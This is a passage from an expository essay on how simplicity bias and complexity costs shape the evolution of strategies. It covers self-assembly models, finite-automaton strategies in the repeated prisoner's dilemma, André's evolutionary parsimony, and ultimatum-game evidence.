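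In *How symmetry and complexity shape three-dimensional programmable self-assembly*, Agrawal, Bohlin and Louis (2026) show how different symmetry and simplicity can be. They replaced the flat tiles with cubes that stick together face to face. Four cubes in a square have the same symmetries as four cubes in a row. The square needs only one kind of cube and three kinds of interface, including a neutral one that binds to nothing. One kind of cube is enough because each cube can attach to the next at a right angle until the loop closes.

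A row of four cubes needs three kinds of cube and five kinds of interface. The end cubes must differ from the middle ones because they have to stop the growth. The two middle cubes must also differ from each other. If they were identical, they would have to join either by the same face, which can't bind to a copy of itself, or by opposite faces, which would extend the row forever. Agrawal and colleagues drew a billion sets of assembly rules at random. Of the seven possible shapes with four cubes, the square appeared most often and the row least often.

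In this model, a row of n cubes takes n/2 + 1 kinds of cube (with n/2 rounded down), so a row of 20 takes 11 kinds, even though a row is about as simple as a shape can be when described in English. A computer program that prints the row needs to store little more than the number n, but the cubes have no mechanism for counting, so the rules have to specify the length. The rules wouldn't have to do this in a related model of self-assembly, where a tile may need several bonds at once to attach, because that model can carry out any computation.

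When the rules can use a symmetry, shapes with that symmetry appear far more often than their number would suggest. There are about 10^14 shapes with 20 cubes, and only one has every symmetry of a cube. About one in 30 of the rule sets that made a 20-cube shape made that one.

### How selection builds long descriptions

Evolution can still produce complex phenotypes. There are so many of them that one or another turns up often, as with the lists of moves in the small language. About nine million biomorphs have only two genotypes each, so a random genotype produces one of these rarest figures roughly 40% of the time. More importantly, selection can build a particular complex phenotype in steps.

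Dawkins once forgot to record the genotype of an insect-shaped biomorph and had trouble breeding it again. Martin and colleagues studied a similar beetle-shaped biomorph, which only four of the 46 million genotypes produce. Finding it by drawing genotypes at random would take about 11.5 million tries. But the beetle is 13 mutations away from a biomorph that is just a dot, and each step has at most 18 possible mutations. If every step on that route were an advantage, evolution would reach the beetle in no more than about 230 trial mutations on average.

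We can measure the effect of selection here in bits. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, use the KL divergence between the probabilities of outcomes with and without selection. If selection makes an outcome certain that would otherwise have had probability P, the divergence is log2(1/P) bits, which is 23.5 bits for the beetle.

Combining this measure with the upper limit on P(p) shows that selection has to supply at least aK̃ + b bits to make a phenotype with estimated complexity K̃ certain. If evolution had to find the phenotype in a single random draw, the minimum expected wait would grow exponentially with K̃, but it grows only linearly if selection can add bits at a steady rate. A phenotype with a description twice as long might then take about twice as long to evolve.

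Motoo Kimura and later Robert Worden derived strict limits on how fast selection can add bits, using models that leave out chance. Hledík and colleagues prove a more general limit. The information gained in a generation is at most N × C, where N is the population size and C is the cost of selection, a measure in bits of how much fitness varies. (The limit is twice as high if selection acts on both parents.) For example, if the fittest individual has twice the average number of offspring, C is at most one bit.

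The gain can be much smaller than this limit. With very strong selection, a population may gain only one bit per unit of cost, because most of the cost goes into making a mutation spread quickly, while only the final outcome counts toward the gain. With weak selection, it can gain up to N bits per unit. This is why Kimura's and Worden's limits were so much stricter. According to *On Non-Random Mating, Adaptive Evolution, and Information Theory*, David MacKay showed that populations that recombine their genes can acquire information faster than asexual ones. Recombination can bring together useful mutations from different individuals that would otherwise compete.

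A long description can also be spread thinly over a genome. Hledík and colleagues simulated a population of 40 with 1,000 sites, where the better variant at each site raised fitness by 1%. Selection maintained 88 bits of information about the trait while using only 0.0012 bits per generation, and each site held less than a tenth of a bit.

All this depends on whether the intermediate steps are advantageous. Peck and Waxman (2025), in *How Can We Measure the Information Created by Natural Selection?*, describe two extremes for a genome of five million sites. If every site affects fitness independently, evolution eventually reaches the best of all 4^5,000,000 genomes. If a change at any site alters the effects of changes at all the others, the fitness landscape is so rugged that the population gets stuck on a nearby peak after about 17 useful mutations. Any single change from there is harmful,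 so every site looks as if selection had shaped it, but almost the whole sequence is still random. A long genome is therefore not good evidence that selection has put a lot of information into it.

### From shapes to strategies

Most of this evidence is about shapes, whereas a strategy determines behaviour over time. The closest case to a strategy is a model of the chemical cycle that controls cell division in budding yeast. Johnston and colleagues chose the model's 156 parameters at random five million times and recorded when the concentration of one key substance rose and fell. Simple patterns were exponentially more common than complex ones, and the natural pattern was both the simplest and the most common they found. However, they drew each parameter from a range between a quarter and twice its natural value, so the sample was centred roughly on the natural cycle, which may explain part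 of the result.

The counting argument applies to any inherited strategy, since more genotypes produce a strategy that depends on less of the genome. But tit for tat may depend on a lot of it. An animal that plays it has to recognise its partner, distinguish help from refusal and remember what happened last time. If the species already has these abilities for other reasons, tit for tat might need only one small change. Otherwise it could be like the row of cubes, with a short description in English and a long one in the code that mutation changes.

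Small size limits this argument, as it did Levin's theorem. Dingle, Camargo and Louis found that the bias towards simplicity was much less clear for RNA of about ten bases than for longer chains. The strategies that game theorists usually compare are also short, so the bias may be unclear for them too. Johnston and colleagues expect little bias in traits that many genes affect, where a population already contains plenty of variation. An animal's general willingness to cooperate could well be such a trait.

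In the tile simulations, a shape's fitness didn't depend on which other shapes were around, but a strategy's payoff depends on what everyone else plays. If always defecting evolves first and spreads, a lone tit-for-tat player loses a little to each defector in the first round and never makes it up, even though a population of tit-for-tat players would do much better. The advantage of arriving first could therefore last much longer for a strategy than for a shape.

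## Repeated prisoner's dilemmas in which complexity costs fitness

Once a strategy has appeared, its complexity can still affect whether it survives. Game theorists study this by subtracting a penalty for complexity from each strategy's payoff, or by favoring the simpler of two strategies with equal payoffs. Most measure a strategy's complexity by counting the states of a finite automaton that plays it.

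### Strategies as finite automata

A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of internal states. Each state has a move, and the other player's move determines the next state. *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Rubinstein, 1986) draws familiar strategies as finite automata. In the table below, every machine starts in state A.

| Strategy | State | Move | Next state if the other cooperates | Next state if the other defects |
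|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | A | cooperate | A | A |
| Always defect | A | defect | A | A |
| Tit for tat | A | cooperate | A | B |
| | B | defect | A | B |
| Grim trigger | A | cooperate | A | B |
| | B | defect | B | B |

Always cooperating and always defecting take one state each. Tit for tat takes two, because it has to remember the other player's last move. Grim trigger, which cooperates until the other player defects and then defects forever, also takes two. Counting states can rank strategies differently from description length. In the small language from the first section, always cooperating, always defecting and tit for tat all take four bits.

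Rubinstein assumes that a player has to maintain every state in its machine, so each state slightly reduces the player's payoff in every round, even if the player never uses it.

### How always cooperating undoes tit for tat

Suppose the payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0, each state subtracts 0.01 from a strategy's payoff per round, and each round has a 99% chance of being followed by another, so a match lasts 100 rounds on average. This table gives each strategy's average payoff per round after the deduction for its states.

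| | Against tit for tat | Against always cooperate | Against always defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat | 2.98 | 2.98 | 0.97 |
| Always cooperate | 2.99 | 2.99 | −0.01 |
| Always defect | 1.03 | 4.99 | 0.99 |

Among tit-for-tat players, a mutant that always cooperates gets the same payoffs but saves the cost of one state, which is 0.01 per round. If players leave offspring in proportion to what they earn, unconditional cooperators gain on tit for tat by about a third of a percent per generation and grow from 1% of the population to half of it in about 1,400 generations. At around that point, a defector would start to earn more than anyone else. If the cooperators have taken over completely by the time a defector appears, it earns 4.99 against their 2.99, and its descendants grow from 1% of the population to 99% in fewer than 20 generations. Everyone then earns about 0.99 per round, about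 2 less than when everyone played tit for tat.

Without a complexity cost, unconditional cooperators could spread only by chance. The cost gives them a small, steady advantage.

The complexity cost also makes it harder for tit for tat to return. Tit-for-tat players do better than defectors only if they meet each other often enough, which requires them to make up about 1% of the population. Without the complexity cost, half that share would be enough.

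A few defectors would protect tit for tat. If they make up more than about 1% of the population, unconditional cooperators lose more to them than they gain from having fewer states. But defectors do badly among tit-for-tat players, so to keep their share at 1%, about one newborn in 150 would have to be a new defector. *Integrated strong reciprocity enables productive punishment and protective defection* (2026) describes a related effect in a model where players respond to each other's reputations. A strategy that combines such reciprocity with punishment loses to always cooperating as soon as being conditional slightly reduces fitness. A version that also passes on help it has received can survive a modest reduction, because it coexists with defectors, who keep rival conditional strategies from invading.

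### Fewer states as a tie-breaker

In Rubinstein's model, players care first about their average payoff over infinitely many rounds, and prefer a machine with fewer states only when it earns the same. This is meant to approximate a very small penalty for complexity, although nothing is deducted from the payoffs. A solution is a pair of machines such that, at every stage of the game, neither player can earn more with another machine or earn the same with fewer states.

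Two tit-for-tat machines fail this test because neither ever reaches its defecting state, so each player can drop that state. Grim trigger fails for the same reason. Rubinstein proved that no solution leads to steady mutual cooperation. The players either defect forever or take turns exploiting each other. With his payoffs, each player gets 2 per round from mutual cooperation and 0 from mutual defection. Strict alternation gives each player 3 and −1 in turn, an average of 1.

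To take turns, a machine needs one state that defects and one that cooperates. It leaves the defecting state only after the other player has cooperated, and it always returns there after cooperating once. If the other player doesn't cooperate on its turn, the machine goes on defecting. The machine can therefore punish the other player without needing an extra state. Rubinstein compares unused states to institutions and human abilities, which tend to decay when nobody uses them.

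The result depends on when players can simplify. In *The Structure of Nash Equilibrium in Repeated Games with Finite Automata* (Rubinstein and Abreu 1988), players choose their machines once, before the game starts. A machine can then defect in the first round and cooperate from the second round on, keeping the defecting state as a threat. The machine will use both states, so neither is redundant when the player chooses it. If players could change machines after the first round, they would drop the defecting state. According to *Dynamic Stability in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma Played by Finite Automata* (Schlag 1993), choosing once allows symmetric equilibria with average payoffs as close as one likes to any level from mutual defection to mutual cooperation.

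*Bounded Rationality, Strategy Simplification, and Equilibrium* (Chen, 2010) considers players who simplify their strategies only if this gives the other player no reason to change strategy. Such players keep grim trigger, because dropping its defecting state would give the other player a reason to defect. Natural selection has no such foresight. In the worked example, unconditional cooperators spread even though their success lets defectors in. So the same preference for simplicity could remove a threat from an evolved agent but leave it in a carefully designed one.

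### Machines that use all their states

Binmore and Samuelson (1992), in *Evolutionary stability in repeated games played by finite automata*, kept Rubinstein's tie-breaking rule but asked which machines could resist mutants. Without complexity costs, no strategy in the repeated prisoner's dilemma is evolutionarily stable, because there is always some mutant that behaves identically. Binmore and Samuelson changed the definition so that complexity can settle some of these ties. Volij (2001), in *In defense of DEFECT*, sets out their test. A common machine S is stable if every possible mutant T meets three conditions:

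1. T earns no more against S than S earns against itself.
2. If those payoffs are equal, T earns no more against itself than S earns against T.
3. If those payoffs are equal as well, T has at least as many states as S.

Payoffs are again averages over infinitely many rounds, so losing one round doesn't change them. Always cooperating fails the first condition, because a defector earns more against it. Always defecting fails the second condition. A tit-for-tat mutant loses only the first round against a defector, so both average 1, but two tit-for-tat players average 3 each when they play each other. Tit for tat fails the third condition, because a mutant that always cooperates earns the same with one fewer state.

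One machine that can pass is "tat for tit", which also has two states. It starts by defecting and switches states whenever the other player defects. Two copies both defect in the first round, switch, and cooperate from then on. If one player later defects, the other goes back to defecting. Against someone who always cooperates, tat for tit keeps defecting, so an unconditional cooperator can't spread. In a 1991 version of the paper, Binmore and Samuelson report that a population of only tat-for-tit machines is viable. More generally, they found that stable populations must maximize the players' total payoff. In a standard prisoner's dilemma, this means the players always cooperate after some opening phase.

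Tat for tit's success depends on the payoffs, however. A player who always defects against it alternates between the payoff for exploiting a cooperator and the payoff for mutual defection. With Schlag's payoffs of 5, 3, 0 and −1, the defector averages 2.5, less than the 3 for mutual cooperation. With 5, 3, 1 and 0, the defector averages 3, so the first condition ends in a tie. Tat for tit then fails the second condition, because it averages only 0.5 against defectors, who average 1 against each other.

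Volij argues that Binmore and Samuelson changed the definition of stability as well as the treatment of complexity. If players use the number of states as a tie-breaker, then under the standard definition of an evolutionarily stable strategy, the number of states comes before the mutant's payoff against its own kind. This reverses the order of Binmore and Samuelson's second and third conditions and makes always defecting the only stable strategy. A tit-for-tat mutant earns as much against defectors as they earn against each other, but it has an extra state, so it fails before its payoff against other tit-for-tat players is considered.

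The order matters because the complexity cost and the share of mutants are both small. Suppose a share y of the population are mutants who play tit for tat, and everyone else defects. Tit for tat gains 2 points per round when it meets another mutant, an average of 2y, but needs one more state than defecting. If each state costs 0.01 points per round, tit for tat does better when y is above 0.5%. Binmore and Samuelson's order treats the cost as smaller than the gain however rare the mutants are, while the standard order treats it as larger however small the cost is.

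Tat for tit also fails the standard test, because it can be replaced by a mutant that Schlag calls a toothless look-alike. This mutant has the same number of states, but it defects until the other player defects and then cooperates forever. Among tat-for-tit players, it behaves as they do and has the same fitness, so it can become common by chance. Defectors can then exploit it. Volij shows that any machine that might be stable and has at least two states has a look-alike of this kind, which ignores the other player's moves. Counting states can't distinguish the two machines, but a measure of mutational distance might, if the mutation that removes the threat of retaliation is rare.

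Schlag reached a similar result in a model where each state in a machine lowers its fitness and successful strategies grow in proportion to their advantage. Always defecting was the only single strategy that could recover from every kind of small invasion. But tat for tit can persist if matches are long, the penalty per state is small, and a few machines are already present that exploit those that behave like tat for tit but cannot punish defection. These exploiters keep the non-punishing machines rare. As matches get longer and the penalty per state shrinks, ever smaller groups of grim-trigger players can take over from defectors.

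Cooper (1996), in *Supergames played by finite automata with finite costs of complexity*, also replaced the tie-breaker with a positive cost, but found that stable populations need not cooperate. Almost any average payoff between mutual defection and mutual cooperation was possible. Cooper attributed this to the cost, but Volij points out that Cooper also used a weaker test, neutral stability, which requires only that no rare mutant does better. According to Volij, this test gives the same range of outcomes with a tie-breaker, so the choice of test explains the difference.

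### Charging for transitions

Counting a machine's states doesn't measure how closely it has to monitor the other player. Tit for tat has as many states as a machine that alternates between cooperation and defection regardless of what the other player does, but only tit for tat has to check the other player's moves. Banks and Sundaram (1990), in *Repeated games, finite automata, and complexity*, used a measure that accounts for this kind of monitoring. As DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton describe it in *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, the measure also counts how many different states each of a machine's states can lead to. Under this measure, the only stable outcomes are equilibria of the one-shot game, so in the prisoner's dilemma both players always defect.

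Rubinstein's turn-taking machine shows how penalizing complexity can undermine cooperation. In its defecting state, the machine moves on if the other player cooperates and stays there otherwise. As long as both players take their turns, it uses only the first of these transitions. Rubinstein's model doesn't penalize the unused transition, but if it did, the player would be better off without it. The machine would then alternate whatever the other player did, so the other player would have no reason to cooperate when its turn came. Every threat has this weakness, because it requires a response that the machine doesn't use while the threat is working.

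Rubinstein called his own measure of complexity naive and suggested that others might take transitions into account. Doing so removes every cooperative outcome in his model, even though the game and the players' desire for simplicity stay the same.

### Larger costs and larger populations

If complexity is only a tie-breaker, we can't study what happens as the penalty for it grows. Van Veelen and García (2012), in *In and out of equilibrium II*, define fitness as the average payoff minus a penalty k for each state. They prove that for any positive k, always defecting is evolutionarily stable, and that no group of mutants can displace it unless their share of the population exceeds a minimum that is the same for every group. No other strategy is evolutionarily stable. Some cooperative strategies are neutrally stable if k is low enough and matches last long enough, but when matches can end,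 even these must start by defecting.

Even so, complexity costs did not always lead to near-total defection in van Veelen and García's simulations, which used payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0 and costs of 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and zero. Cooperation rose as the cost fell, approaching the cost-free level as the cost neared zero. In games that never ended, a cost of 0.1 brought cooperation close to zero. But removing the cost didn't produce full cooperation, because some strategies that cooperate only part of the time can then also keep punishments they don't use.

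The theorem and the simulations give different results because a population can leave an evolutionarily stable strategy through a mutant that is only slightly less fit. For example, one version of tit for tat defects first and then copies its opponent's last move. Among defectors, its only disadvantage is the fitness it loses by having a second state. If it takes over by chance, ordinary tit for tat can then invade easily.

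How likely this is depends on the size of the population. Go back to payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and a cost of 0.01 per state, and suppose that players die one at a time and are replaced by the offspring of others, in proportion to their payoffs. The standard formula for such a population gives these chances that the descendants of one mutant eventually take over:

| Population | Mutant with no advantage or disadvantage | Copier that defects first, among defectors | Always cooperate, among tit-for-tat players |
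|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 in 50 | 1 in 65 | 1 in 46 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2.5 million | 1 in 290 |

The cost hardly matters in the small population, but in the large one it almost eliminates this route out of defection and makes an unconditional cooperator over three times as likely to replace tit for tat. Routes into cooperation usually add states, while routes out often remove them, so a cost makes cooperation harder to reach and easier to lose. Van Veelen and García's simulations also showed less cooperation in large populations. In the version published under the same title, van Veelen and García (2019) conclude that average cooperation can range from zero to its level without costs, depending on the cost and the population size.

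### Predicting agents whose costs are unknown

Even for simple machines, the ranking depends on what we count. The table below compares the number of states, the number of exits (how many different states each state can lead to, summed over all states) and the number of times a machine changes state while playing a copy of itself.

| Strategy | States | Exits | Changes of state against a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
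| Always cooperate | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Always defect | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Tit for tat | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Grim trigger | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Tat for tit | 2 | 4 | 1 |

Tit for tat is twice as complex as always cooperating by the first measure, four times as complex by the second and equally complex by the third. Ho (1996), in *Finite automata play repeated prisoner's dilemma with information processing costs*, compared two kinds of complexity penalty in simulated evolution. The population defected often at first but learned to cooperate. A penalty on the number of states prevented this shift, but a penalty on how often a machine changed state did not. The latter result makes sense for tit for tat, which never changes state when it plays a copy of itself. Van Veelen and García caution that Ho's runs lasted only 100 generations, which is probably too short to support strong conclusions.

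Penalizing complexity can even help tit for tat. If both players know how many rounds there will be, the best reply to tit for tat is to cooperate until the last round and then defect, but this requires keeping track of the round. *Game Theory with Costly Computation* (2008) shows that if there is any penalty for using memory, tit for tat is an equilibrium in a long enough game. For example, a machine with a separate state for each of 100 rounds would lose 5 points if each state carried a one-off penalty of 0.05, and it would gain only 2 points from the final defection. But if tit for tat is also penalized for remembering the last move, always cooperating again has the smaller penalty.

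Knowing that an agent prefers simple strategies tells us little about whether it will cooperate. We would also need to know which kinds of complexity reduce its fitness, how large the reduction is compared with the payoffs, and how many others it competed with. If each state in a strategy greatly reduces fitness and the population is large, we can reasonably predict defection. If only changes of state reduce fitness, simplicity gives us no reason to expect tit for tat to lose to always cooperating.

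It can be hard to work out how much complexity reduces fitness, even for an agent we can examine. An animal has to feed its brain whether or not it uses every part, which resembles Rubinstein's assumption that maintaining states lowers a player's payoff. But the memory that lets the animal punish a cheat may also help it find food or avoid rivals, in which case the ability to punish reduces its fitness little further. The losses can also add up across many different games, so one complicated general rule may reduce fitness less than a separate simple rule for each game, as DiGiovanni and colleagues argue.

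Always cooperating is unstable under all these ways of counting complexity, because a defector is just as simple and earns more against it. We therefore shouldn't expect to meet a population that uses it for long, even though it is tied for the simplest strategy in every column of the table.

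## Evolution that always takes the smallest useful mutation

A penalty for complexity removes a complicated strategy only if a simpler one earns nearly as much. Many complicated strategies survive the penalty because they work well as long as everyone else uses them. Suppose two players cooperate in every other round and defect in between, and each will defect forever if the other defects in a cooperative round. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player who does so gains 2 once and then loses 2 in every later cooperative round. If the chance of a further round is above about 71%, neither player can gain by changing strategy.

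The same threat can enforce cooperation in two rounds out of three, or in any other pattern where the cooperative rounds are frequent enough. The folk theorem generalizes this. If players care enough about later rounds, any achievable pair of average payoffs that gives each player more than mutual defection is the result of some equilibrium. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory*, theorists initially thought that evolution might settle which equilibrium to expect. The usual test checks only whether an established equilibrium survives rare mutants, which Huttegger and Zollman (2010) point out is only a partial account of how a population changes.

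In *Evolutionary parsimony*, Jean-Baptiste André argues that evolution can't reach most complicated equilibria, however well they would work once everyone used them. He first posted the paper in 2023, and *Proceedings of the Royal Society B* has accepted it.

### The rule for a single step

Let P(X, Y) be the payoff of strategy X against strategy Y. André imagines a very large population in which everyone uses a strategy S1, and useful mutations are so rare that each takes over before the next appears. Any strategy can arise by mutation, but some are more likely than others. Evolution can move from S1 to S2 if two conditions hold:

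1. P(S2, S1) > P(S1, S1), so a rare mutant that uses S2 earns more than everyone else.
2. No other strategy that meets this condition is more likely to arise from S1 by mutation.

A strategy is a parsimonious equilibrium if evolution can reach it from a given ancestral strategy through such steps and cannot go any further. The equilibrium may be far from the ancestor, as long as each step was the most likely one available. The formal definition requires every other strategy to earn strictly less against it, but some of the paper's equilibria meet only the weaker condition that no other strategy earns more.

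André ranks mutations by representing each strategy as a finite automaton and counting the changes needed to turn one automaton into another. Going from always defecting to always cooperating takes one change, because only the move differs. Going from always defecting to grim trigger takes four. The first state has to cooperate, the automaton has to stay in that state only while the other player cooperates, and it needs a defecting state with a transition that keeps it there. Tit for tat takes five, because its defecting state also needs a transition back to the cooperating state.

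In the small language from the first section, tit for tat is two mutations away from always defecting, and always cooperating is three away. André considers this kind of similarity misleading. An animal can start cooperating all the time by switching a behaviour on, but cooperating conditionally requires a mechanism that detects what its partner did.

### Fights over a resource

In the hawk-dove game, two individuals compete for something they can't divide, and each either fights or gives way. Suppose that when one fights and the other gives way, the fighter gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both give way, they average 2 each, and if both fight, they injure each other and get −2 each. The players can also see which of them is standing to the north. If everyone fights only when standing to the north, no one gains by doing anything else. The same is true if everyone fights only when standing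 to the south.

André starts with a population that ignores position and fights with a fixed probability p. If p is 0.2, fighting earns 2.8 on average and giving way earns 1.6, so mutants that fight more often spread. A mutant could also fight more often only in the north, but that takes at least two changes, while raising p everywhere takes one. The population therefore moves to the value of p at which fighting and giving way earn the same, which is

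p = (T − R) / (T + S − P − R).

Here T is the payoff for fighting someone who gives way (4), R for both giving way (2), S for giving way to a fighter (0) and P for both fighting (−2), so p is 0.5. The players then earn 1 on average.

No mutant that ignores position can do better now. But suppose fighting is slightly less harmful in the north, by an amount ε, and slightly more harmful in the south. A mutant that fights more often in the north and less often in the south, by δ in each case, gains 0.5εδ. Because no simpler mutant gains anything, this one takes over. The difference in behaviour grows until the northern player always fights and the southern one always gives way, even though the payoffs differ only slightly between the two positions. The average payoff rises to 2, because nobody gets hurt.

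The difference doesn't grow in a game where two players each claim a share of a dollar and both get nothing if their claims total more than a dollar. If both claims start below half, evolution by small steps raises them to half. A 70–30 split by position would also be stable, but a mutant that claims more in both positions is always closer to the current strategy than one that distinguishes between them.

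These results depend on ignoring mutants that only do as well as the rest of the population. Most evolutionary game theorists let such a mutant spread if it does better against its own kind. In the hawk-dove game, a mutant that fights only in the north earns 1 against everyone else, the same as they earn against each other, but 2 against a copy of itself. André shows in a supplement that under the usual rule this mutant would spread even if position made no difference to payoffs. He defends his stricter rule by arguing that two truly different strategies are never exactly equal in nature. If so, two positions are probably never exactly equal either, and we should expect animals in such conflicts to use position anyway.

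### Responders who accept anything

In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder part of a sum of money. If the responder accepts, they divide the money as proposed. Otherwise, neither gets anything. Any division can be an equilibrium. For example, if responders reject everything below 40%, proposers do best by offering exactly 40%, and responders never have to reject an offer.

Suppose responders start by rejecting everything, while proposers offer 40%. A mutant that accepts every offer earns 40%, and so does a mutant that accepts only offers above 30%. By André's count, accepting everything takes one change and accepting selectively takes two, so responders who accept everything take over. Proposers who offer a little less then earn more, and offers fall until responders get nothing. A responder never gains by being selective, because the benefit always comes from the offers it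 accepts.

This outcome depends heavily on how we measure distance. Many models describe a responder by a single number, the lowest offer it accepts. If smaller changes to this number are more likely, a responder who demands 100% is closer to one who demands 40% than to one who accepts anything. The 40% responder takes over first, and then neither side can gain by changing, so the offer stays at 40%. The outcome also depends on the ancestor, because an animal that already turns down poor food may need only a small change to turn down a poor share.

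### Full reciprocity or none

André's third application is a repeated game between an investor and a responder. In each round, the investor can give up some payoff to help the responder, who can then give up some payoff to reward the investor. There are three kinds of match, and only the responder knows which kind they are in. Suppose investing reduces the investor's payoff by 1, a reward transfers 2 from the responder to the investor, and matches last ten rounds on average.

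| Kind of match | Share of matches | Responder's benefit from an investment | What the investor gets back |
|---|---|---|---|
| By-product | 20% | 5 | 3, automatically |
| Trust | 40% | 5 | 2, if the responder rewards |
| Inefficient | 40% | 0 | 2, if the responder rewards |

At first, investors never invest and responders never reward. Always investing is one change away, but it loses 4 per match on average. An investor that tries once and continues only if it gets something back earns 3.2, because it gains more in by-product matches than it loses testing the others. This strategy is four changes away, but it takes over because no smaller change is useful.

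Responders now earn the most by rewarding only in trust matches. They average 22 per match, since their investors keep investing. Responders who never reward average 12, and those who always reward average 10 because they waste rewards in inefficient matches. This takes three changes and results in full cooperation in trust matches.

Rewarding in every other round would also be an equilibrium if investors expected it. But to reach it, one side would have to start counting rounds before the other did, and counting brings no benefit against a partner that doesn't count. Counting also takes more changes, nine instead of four for the investor and eight instead of three for the responder. Evolution of this kind therefore can't reach any such pattern.

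Reciprocity may still fail to evolve. Another investor, also four changes from the ancestor, continues only after an automatic return and ignores rewards from the responder. As long as no responder gives rewards, the two kinds of investor behave identically and earn the same. If the one that ignores rewards takes over, responders never gain by rewarding, and cooperation in trust matches never starts. The theory can't predict which investor will take over, and André says the outcome depends on the details of each case.

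In the ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemma, his strict rule prevents cooperation altogether, because a lone reciprocator among defectors earns no more than they do. He regards this as realistic, since all known cases of reciprocity in nature involve some by-product benefit. Under the usual rule, grim trigger can replace always defecting, but versions that cooperate only in certain rounds can't, because they are at least seven changes away. Grim trigger can do this only if we ignore what the first mutant loses by cooperating in the first round. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, that loss is one point, which is enough to stop the mutant in a very large population.

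### Strategies that punish themselves

A complexity cost wouldn't remove the alternating pattern described at the start of this section. Once everyone uses the pattern, a player who stops counting rounds loses far more than they save by avoiding a small penalty for extra states. André's rule does exclude the pattern, because the rule concerns how a strategy arises. The investor's readiness to stop investing can pass both tests. Investors use it in every inefficient match, so it doesn't become redundant as tit for tat's defecting state does.

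Game theorists also remove implausible equilibria by requiring subgame perfection, which means that each player must respond as well as possible in every situation that could arise, even those that never do. In the ultimatum game, this gives the same answer as parsimony, because a responder does better to accept a low offer than to reject it.

In the investment game, the two conflict. An investor that goes unrewarded once in a trust match stops investing forever, although the responder would reward it again if it continued. To make stopping the best response, theorists have the responder punish itself by never rewarding again after one failure to reward. This rule takes four changes instead of three and never benefits the responder, so it can't evolve by parsimonious steps.

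Under parsimony, evolved agents can therefore respond badly to situations their ancestors never faced. Meeting a completely unfamiliar kind of agent would be such a situation, so the theory is of limited help in predicting what an alien would do.

### How mutation changes the winner

In *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation*, García and Traulsen (2012) show that the most common strategy depends heavily on which mutations are likely. They simulated a repeated prisoner's dilemma with the eight strategies that have four-bit descriptions in the small language, and they kept the payoffs the same while changing the mutations. When every strategy could mutate into every other with equal probability, tit for tat was the most common over a wide range of conditions. When each mutation changed only one bit, always defecting overtook tit for tat at much weaker selection. When they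 swapped the codes of two other strategies, the most common one under strong selection was a strategy that defects once and then always cooperates.

An example with two strategies, A and B, shows why. Suppose a single A mutant is ten times as likely to take over a population of B as a single B mutant is to take over a population of A, but mutations from B to A are twenty times rarer than mutations from A to B. The population will then spend about two thirds of its time at B. García and Traulsen found a similar effect in a game where individuals can contribute to a common pot, punish those who don't, or stay out. When all mutations were equally likely, most individuals contributed and punished. When mutations from staying out to taking part were rare enough, most individuals stayed out.

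These results support André's view that mutation can decide between equilibria, but they also make his choice of distance more important. He cites evidence from bacteria that small beneficial mutations are more common than large ones, but those studies measured how much a mutation changed fitness, not how many states or transitions it added to a strategy. He also grants that a mutation with a large effect can be more likely than one with a small effect, for example when many different mutations can disable the same gene. His rule can allow for this because it only needs a ranking of mutations by probability, but we would have to know that ranking.

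The rule also treats the most likely step as certain. Suppose one simple mutant has a 1% chance of appearing in some period, and a thousand complicated ones have a 0.01% chance each. The simple mutant is a hundred times as likely to appear as any particular complicated one, but one of the complicated ones will appear first about 91% of the time. André accepts that parsimony should be a matter of degree, and says it works because the strategies it excludes are extremely improbable. That is plausible for counting rounds, which takes five extra changes on each side, but less convincing for the ultimatum game, where a selective responder takes only one extra change and can set its minimum at many different levels.

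### People who reject low offers

Responders in ultimatum experiments sometimes reject low offers. According to the summary in *"Anything Goes" in an Ultimatum Game?* (Vanderschraaf, 2025), the most common offers in societies with a lot of cooperation and trade are 40% to 50% of the total, and responders reject offers below 20% about half the time. In some societies with less cooperation and trade, people make much lower offers and responders hardly ever reject them.

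People who reject low offers in the ultimatum game may be making mistakes. A mistake that barely lowers the responder's payoff can persist for a long time, and proposers then do better to offer more. In *Evolution and the ultimatum game*, Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021) examined models of this kind, including one by Rand and colleagues (2013). In that model, the minimum offer a mutant will accept is a random number between 0 and 100%, so it averages 50% whatever its parent's minimum was. Mutation therefore pushes minimums up while selection pushes them down. When Akdeniz and van Veelen limited each mutation to a change of at most 10 percentage points, average offers and minimums fell.

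Much weaker selection can raise the averages to human levels, but the models still predict the wrong distribution. If rejecting an offer only reduces fitness, low minimums should be more common than high ones. Akdeniz and van Veelen pooled eight experiments in which responders chose in advance which offers to accept, and found that more people set their minimum between 25% and 50% than below 25%. They conclude that no model in which rejection only reduces fitness can explain the data.

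Vanderschraaf suggests that people consider only some of the possible strategies. With five possible offers, a responder has 32 strategies, one for each set of offers it might accept. When Vanderschraaf simulated evolution with all 32, proposers settled on the lowest offer in 63% of 10,000 runs. With only the five strategies that set a minimum acceptable offer, they usually ended up offering substantially more. This makes sense because half of the 32 strategies accept the lowest offer, but only one of the five does. Low offers can therefore evolve even when selective responders are common from the start, whereas André arrives at low offers in a different way.

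Another possibility is that rejecting low offers used to be advantageous. If proposers can find out what a responder will accept, a responder known to accept anything will get less. Under André's rule, selective responders could then evolve, because those who accept everything can't get the same benefit. But proposers have no reason to find out what each responder will accept until responders differ, so something else would have to start the process. André, Debove and Baumard have argued that people became fair because they could choose their partners.

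The experiments are therefore evidence against the ultimatum game as a model of how humans evolved, but not clearly against the rule itself. This also makes the rule hard to test, because we can explain almost any selective behaviour by supposing that it once had a direct benefit. To predict whether a stranger will reject a low offer, we would need to know whether its ancestors dealt with partners who could learn about them or go elsewhere, and we can't infer that from how simple its strategy is.

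## Tournaments and simulations in which complex strategies win

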